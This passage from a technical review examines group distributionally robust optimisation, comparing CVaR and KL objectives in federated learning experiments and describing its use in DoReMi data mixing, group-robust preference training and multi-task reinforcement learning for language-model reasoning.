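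Part of FGDRO-KL's five-point lead over FedAvg may come from balancing the groups, because FedAvg normally weights clients by size. Guo and Yang do not specify whether their FedAvg weights clients by size or equally. In single-machine experiments, Idrissi and colleagues found that sampling the groups equally was enough to match group DRO on this dataset.

Camelyon17 and PovertyMap test how well a model transfers to hospitals or regions that supplied no training data. The group DRO bound does not cover such hospitals or regions, so FGDRO-CVaR's weak score on Camelyon17 does not show that it failed to protect its worst training hospital. A small K may hurt transfer, because a model that learns mainly from one or two hospitals sees less variety. DRFA, which corresponds to K = 1, had the lowest score. Chen and colleagues had a finer choice of K because they divided the same hospitals' data into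 30 groups by slide.

On iWildCam, each client combines about 30 camera locations, so a client's average can hide a poor result at one location. Macro F1 averages over species, some of which are extremely rare. The largest class has 48,021 times as many training images as the smallest. A high score mostly means that the model recognises rare species, which may be spread over several clients.

Guo and Yang do not define the worst accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it is also probably not a client's. When the Dirichlet parameter is 10, the clients have similar data, yet FedAvg's average accuracy was 67.4% and its worst was 36.2%. This gap is much easier to explain if the worst accuracy is for one of the five reduced classes.

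These scores don't measure the convergence rates, which apply to each algorithm's own training objective. The table ranks models by test performance after a fixed number of steps, so FGDRO-CVaR's better results on PovertyMap and one CIFAR-10 split don't contradict its slower proven rate.

### How much of the gain comes from Adam

FGDRO-KL-Adam's improvement on Pile is by far the largest in the table. Converted from logarithms, its worst-domain perplexity is 37, compared with about 1,400 for FedAdam, 2,800 for FGDRO-KL and 3,200 for FedAvg. A perplexity of 3,200 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,200 equally likely tokens. The methods with plain SGD steps had hardly learned to model text, so the gap of 0.21 between FGDRO-KL and FGDRO-CVaR is weak evidence about which objective is better for a working language model.

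To separate the effects of Adam and KL, one would need all four combinations:

| Worst log-perplexity on Pile | Local steps without Adam | Local steps with Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 8.085 (FedAvg) | Not reported |
| KL objective | 7.932 (FGDRO-KL) | 3.608 (FGDRO-KL-Adam) |

Without Adam, switching from FedAvg to FGDRO-KL lowers the log-perplexity by 0.15. Some of this reduction may not be due to the KL objective, because FGDRO-KL also averages past gradients, unlike FedAvg. Switching to Adam with the KL objective lowers the log-perplexity by a further 4.32, so Adam probably accounts for most of the improvement.

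Guo and Yang's LocalAdam algorithm minimises the average loss with Adam steps on the clients, but they report it only in a separate plot, where it outperforms FedAdam. This result supports their view that Adam works better on the clients than on the server. It also makes FedAdam an inadequate control for FGDRO-KL-Adam, because the two differ in both the objective and where Adam runs.

On the more uneven CIFAR-10 split, FedAdam gained 17 points over FedAvg without any group weights, while FGDRO-KL gained 4 without Adam. Adam lowered scores on iWildCam with either objective, leaving FedAdam 14 points below FedAvg and FGDRO-KL-Adam 7 points below FGDRO-KL. It also lowered FGDRO-KL's score on the worst CivilComments group by 2.9 points. PovertyMap is the best case for combining Adam with KL, because FGDRO-KL-Adam reached a worst-region correlation of 0.783, while neither FedAdam nor FGDRO-KL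 improved on FedAvg's 0.730. There is no LocalAdam result for PovertyMap either, so the gain could still come from Adam on the clients alone.

### Fewer communication rounds

Guo and Yang varied the number of local steps per round on Camelyon17 and found that FGDRO-CVaR and FGDRO-KL-Adam could take many steps between communications without losing accuracy.

That is useful in practice, but Camelyon17 is an easy test. It has only three clients, all of equal size, and accuracy is measured on a fourth hospital. The client weights can drift towards equality between rounds, as in the worked example for FGDRO-KL. A longer interval could therefore weaken the protection of the worst training hospital without lowering accuracy on the new one. Repeating the experiment on Pile and recording the worst domain's loss would be more informative.

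Using fewer rounds also doesn't eliminate the time spent on local steps. On Camelyon17, the average running time was 4.6 hours for FedAvg, 7.2 for both FGDRO-CVaR and FGDRO-KL, and 7.5 for FGDRO-KL-Adam. FGDRO-CVaR can skip the gradient on inactive clients, but this did not make it faster than FGDRO-KL, perhaps because each round has to wait for the slowest client.

### Independent comparisons of CVaR and KL

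No other study appears to have rerun FGDRO-CVaR and FGDRO-KL together on these datasets. The closest independent comparison is in an older paper, *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data*, which compared its own CVaR method with Tilted-ERM, a method that minimises the KL objective. The tasks were recognising characters from 1,730 writers in EMNIST and classifying the sentiment of tweets from 877 users in Sent140. The table gives the 90th percentile of the error rate across test clients (the rate that a tenth of them exceed), in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

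| Method | EMNIST, linear | EMNIST, convolutional | Sent140, linear | Sent140, recurrent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 49.7 | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| KL (Tilted-ERM) | 48.6 | 25.5 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 49.1 | 26.2 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 48.4 | 23.7 | 46.6 | 50.5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 50.3 | 25.5 | 51.4 | 86.5 |

At its best setting, CVaR was within two points of KL on every task. The choice of tail mattered more than the choice between CVaR and KL. Averaging over the worst half of the clients gave the lowest error for the convolutional network, but averaging over the worst tenth performed very badly for the recurrent one. KL had a tuning advantage because the experimenters tried eight values of λ and reported the one with the lowest 90th-percentile error on the test clients. Picking the best of the three CVaR settings in the table gives CVaR a similar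 but smaller advantage.

Khan and colleagues provide more recent evidence from speech experiments, a setting further from federated learning. About 60% of the improvement from the plain worst-group objective (CVaR with K = 1) to KL with λ = 1 came from Portuguese, the language with the least training data. Its error fell from 20.0% to 17.7%. The comparison does not include CVaR with a larger K, which would also have spread the weight over several groups.

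*Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compared KL with a smoothed form of CVaR, both applied to single examples. When the worst case was limited to reweighting the examples, accuracy was 52.4% with KL and 41.7% with CVaR. When the examples could also be moved, with a penalty based on the Sinkhorn distance (a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance), CVaR did better, reaching 69.1% against 65.8% for KL.

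*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compared ERM, group DRO and CVaR, but not KL, on CivilComments. It trained every method on the same fixed text features and repeated the runs 20 times. Its own group-based method raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points over ERM and lowered mean accuracy by 6 points. A similar experiment that added KL and tuned both K and λ on validation data would isolate the effect of the objective much better than the federated experiments do.

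## Group DRO in language-model training

In the federated Pile experiment, Guo and Yang used group DRO only to find a fixed weight for each text domain. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) had already used this idea in *DoReMi* to choose the mix of training text for a large language model. The groups are domains such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web pages, and each domain's weight is its share of the training data. Developers had mostly set these shares by intuition or by training many models on different mixtures and testing each one.

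### How DoReMi sets the domain weights

DoReMi trains two small models to choose the data for a large one:

1. Train a small reference model in the usual way on a default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. Each batch samples the domains equally. A domain's excess loss is the proxy's loss per token minus the reference model's loss on the same text. The exponential update raises the weights of domains with high excess loss, and the proxy then takes a step on the weighted loss.
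3. Average the weights over all the steps of the proxy's training. Discard the proxy, and train the large model with ordinary methods on data sampled according to the averaged weights.

The objective is the maximum over domains, with no cap on their weights and no KL penalty. After each update, the algorithm mixes the weights with a uniform distribution, in proportions of 99.9% to 0.1%, so that no domain's weight reaches zero.

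Convex theory gives a reason to average the group weights. When losses are convex, the averages approach fixed weights of the kind Sagawa and colleagues proved to exist, so ordinary training with them could recover the robust model. Such group weights may not exist for neural networks, and no theorem shows that those found with a small model will suit one 30 times larger.

### Excess loss with two domains

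Suppose the domains are chat logs and code. People's replies are hard to predict, so even a perfect model has a loss of 3.0 per token on chat, compared with 1.0 on code. The domain weights start equal, and their step size is 1, as in DoReMi.

| | Chat logs | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest attainable loss | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Reference model's loss | 3.10 | 1.20 |
| Proxy's current loss | 3.15 | 1.80 |
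| Excess loss | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Next weight, using raw loss | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Next weight, using excess loss | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Weighting by raw loss shifts weight to chat, where the proxy has almost nothing left to learn. Oren and colleagues had the same problem with news. Using excess loss instead shifts the weight to code.

The correction depends on how good the reference model is. If that model had seen little code and had a loss of 1.9 on it, the proxy's loss of 1.8 would count as no excess, even though a loss of 1.0 is attainable. Xie and colleagues therefore also tried repeating the procedure, using each round's weights as the mixture for the next reference model. On the GLaM dataset, a mixture of web pages, books, conversations and other text, the weights settled within three rounds.

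DoReMi also sets each token's negative excess loss to zero before averaging. This creates the same kind of bias as sampled losses do in the CVaR objective. If the proxy's loss is 1 lower than the reference's on half of a domain's tokens and 1 higher on the other half, the true average excess is zero, but the clipped average is 0.5. A domain can therefore gain weight just because the two models make different mistakes on it.

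### Results on the Pile in 2023

The main experiment used the Pile, a text collection with 22 domains. Domain weights found with 280-million-parameter models set the data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model, which trained for 200,000 steps on at most 105 billion tokens. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's default mixture. It matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, 2.6 times faster.

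Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, rose from 11% of the data to 61%, while arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Perplexity improved on every domain, including those whose share fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training on the domains in between also improves the model on the others.

The proxies themselves did much worse than the models trained on resampled data. The table gives log-perplexity, so lower is better:

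| Model | Worst domain | Average | Domains better than default mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280M, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | |
| 280M proxy, trained with group DRO | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| 280M, resampled data | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 1B, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| 1B proxy, trained with group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| 1B, resampled data | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

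At one billion parameters, a model trained with group DRO had a higher worst-domain loss than one trained normally. DoReMi's success therefore supports using its domain weights, but not training a language model with group DRO. Xie and colleagues suspect that scaling the loss works less well than resampling the data.

### Transfer across model sizes

A larger proxy did not reliably give better weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model, worst-domain log-perplexity was 1.63 with weights from a 70M proxy, 1.56 from 150M, 1.46 from 280M and 1.58 from 1B, all lower than the 1.71 with the default mixture. The weights also did not converge as the proxy grew. The 1B proxy gave its largest increase to a different web collection, OpenWebText.

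*DoGE* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reran DoReMi with smaller proxy models on seven text sources. CommonCrawl's weight was 27% with a 60M-parameter proxy and 38% with either an 82M or a 124M proxy. Domain weights changed by an average of 3.7 percentage points between the 60M and 82M proxies, and by 0.9 between the 82M and 124M proxies.

The best domain weights also depend on the amount of data. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the domains that look important in small runs can differ from those that matter at full scale, and that DoReMi's weights oscillate sharply during training. *AutoScale* (2024) extrapolates the weights from several small scales instead of copying them from one. In its comparison, these weights gave better overall performance than DoReMi's.

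### DoReMi against equal sampling

DoReMi's gains on the Pile were relative to a mixture that people had chosen by hand. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, used a harder baseline, which was to sample every source equally and train once. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and measured perplexity averaged over the sources:

| Sources | Equal sampling | Change with DoReMi |
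| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 |

DoReMi was slightly better than equal sampling on three of the six combinations and much worse on two, and it required two extra training runs. None of the other existing methods in the comparison beat equal sampling on all six either. Average perplexity does not favour DoReMi, which aims to reduce the worst excess loss rather than the average. But an increase of five to seven points in average perplexity is a large sacrifice for robustness, and better general performance was also part of the original case for DoReMi.

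Chen and colleagues trace the problem to how the methods estimate the effect of one domain on another. In DoReMi, a domain's weight depends only on its own excess loss. Training on text from a programming forum may also improve predictions on GitHub, but this does not raise the forum's weight. Among the methods that adjust weights during training, those whose implied estimates were closer to the measured effects tended to do better.

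When DoReMi was limited to half the computation of one full run for finding its weights, its deficit on all seven sources grew from 0.7 to 2.3 points, but its deficit on GitHub and C4 shrank from 5.3 to 1.8. This looks more like instability than a consistent loss from stopping early.

### Data mixing in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly avoid the minimax problem. They train many small models on different fixed mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the best predicted performance. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, developed such a method for the Olmo 3 language models. They found that the number of small runs must grow in proportion to the number of domains, and settled on 3(m + 1) runs for m domains, which would be 69 for the Pile's 22. With 30-million-parameter models and 100 tokens per parameter, those runs would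 need about a tenth of the computation of DoReMi's two runs.

This approach requires the ranking of mixtures to transfer from small models to large ones. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.89 between models of at least 15 million parameters and one-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. With one-million-parameter models, the correlation was only 0.73. In a test that ended with 64 domains, their best mixture improved one-billion-parameter models by 12% on downstream tasks over sampling in proportion to domain size, and matched that baseline's final performance in a third of the steps. At a larger scale, *MergeMix* (2026) found that a mixture chosen with an 8B model beat a manually tuned one at 16B.

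*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) improves the choice of small runs. Each trial mixture fills randomly chosen domains up to a cap, which prevents repetition of scarce data, and leaves the others out. This makes the effects of different domains easier to separate, so a linear regression is accurate enough even with 288 domains. In that setting, it improved benchmark accuracy by 11% on average over the best nonlinear competitor. The final mixture fills the most useful domains to their caps first. CVaR weights follow the same greedy rule, but CVaR ranks groups by loss, whereas *LinMix* ranks domains by how much they help on a chosen benchmark.

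These methods optimise average or benchmark performance, so they do not replace group DRO for protecting the worst domain. *GRAPE* (2025) keeps group DRO but treats the target tasks as the groups, and shifts the training mixture to help the tasks that lag behind. The groups it protects are therefore separate from the domains it samples, whereas in DoReMi they are the same.

### Preference training with groups of people

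After pretraining, developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all pairs. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead minimise the largest group loss.

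Their algorithm uses the exponential update with the plain maximum. It samples groups in proportion to their data and divides each sampled loss and gradient by the group's share. In their main experiment, the groups were survey respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. China had 309 of the 2,539 examples and Japan had 712, so the algorithm multiplied the loss and gradient by 8.2 for each Chinese example and by 3.6 for each Japanese one. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to prefer each country's most common answer over a randomly chosen alternative.

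Over five random seeds, the robust method had a lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. The weights rose for the second and fifth groups, where the model was weak before preference training. If the numbering follows the order above, those are Egypt and Japan, two of the three countries with the most data, so the method was correcting for difficulty rather than scarcity of data. In simulations where groups differed in both size and preferences, it also beat reweighting by group size, but on the survey data it was compared only with IPO.

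Ramesh and colleagues use raw loss, which carries the risk that DoReMi's excess loss was meant to remove. A group whose members are split evenly on every question could distort training, as the client with coin-flip labels does in Mohri and colleagues' example.

Their theorem shows that, for convex losses, the average of the models from all T steps has an error of order 1/√T. Training only a language model's last layer meets the theorem's conditions. Training earlier layers makes the loss nonconvex, and the theorem also does not cover AdamW, the optimiser they used for Gemma-2B.

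The method also assumes that each group's preferences stay fixed. *TPO* (2026) allows for uncertainty about the prompts and preferences inside each group, much as Konti and colleagues did by placing balls around group distributions. CVaR also appears in preference training, but the version in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) averages over a model's worst responses and does not protect groups of people.

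### Reasoning tasks as groups

Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for correct answers to problems in mathematics, logic and similar fields. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which shares its initials with the preference method above. Here, a "group" is a set of answers to a single prompt. GRPO subtracts the set's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the set's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely.

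In GRPO, the advantages for each prompt sum to zero, so on freshly sampled answers the main term of the loss is zero whether or not the model solved the problem. The training loss therefore can't be used to find the worst task. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) bases the task weights on the rewards instead.

Using only the lowest reward also made the weights collapse onto whichever task was currently worst, and a number puzzle called Countdown got almost no training after the early steps. The update may be part of the reason. It stores a score for each task, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and changes each score by a gradient step proportional to the task's current weight. A task with weight 0.001 therefore regains weight about a thousand times more slowly than under the usual exponential update.

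To prevent the collapse, they update the scores using

recent improvement + λ × reward

where tasks with low values gain weight. Here λ sets the emphasis on the worst task and is not the KL penalty. A task that the model always solves and one that it always fails both show no improvement, so only the reward term tells them apart. The resulting rule is neither CVaR nor KL.

Task weights alone are not enough, because a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong has zero advantages and contributes nothing. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the prompts in the first and 20% in the second have zero advantages. The first task supplies only a fifth of the useful prompts, those with nonzero advantages. Ramesh and colleagues keep sampling until each task's share of the useful prompts matches its intended weight.

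Qwen-2.5-3B was trained on Countdown, logic puzzles and pattern-completion problems. Worst-task accuracy was 16 to 28 points higher than with GRPO in the settings with three and nine tasks. The lead over DAPO, a stronger baseline that also discards uninformative prompts, was about 6 points. With nine tasks, raising λ improved the worst task but lowered average accuracy. On a 7B model with mathematics, science and pattern problems, the lead over DAPO was 12.6 points. These are the clearest worst-group gains from group weighting in language-model training, but the evidence is experimental, with no convergence theorem for the trained networks.

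### Difficulty levels as groups

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prompt-GDRO, which groups mathematics problems by how often at least one of eight recent answers from the model was correct. The method keeps a moving average of each group's loss and multiplies the group's advantages by an exponential of that average. For fixed groups, this approximates the KL objective up to a constant.

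A second method, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights alone and varies how many answers the model generates per problem, with the same total. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct, at each run's best checkpoint:

| Qwen3 base model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
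| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods beat GRPO by about five to seven points, so gains of this size are possible without reweighting the problems. The table also measures overall performance. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

Prompt-GDRO probably does not minimise a worst-group loss in the usual sense. Its bin scores come from the GRPO loss, which barely distinguishes success from failure on fresh answers. In the main experiments, most of the weight went to bins 6 to 8 of ten rather than to the problems the model almost always failed. The problems in each bin also change as the model improves. A bin for problems with a success rate below 10% will always have a low success rate, because problems leave it as soon as the model learns to solve them. The method is better understood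 as a curriculum that concentrates on problems the model sometimes solves.

Panaganti and colleagues prove a regret bound for the average of the models over time, assuming the losses are bounded and convex. The bound also treats the bins as fixed, and they offer it only as a guiding principle for deep networks.
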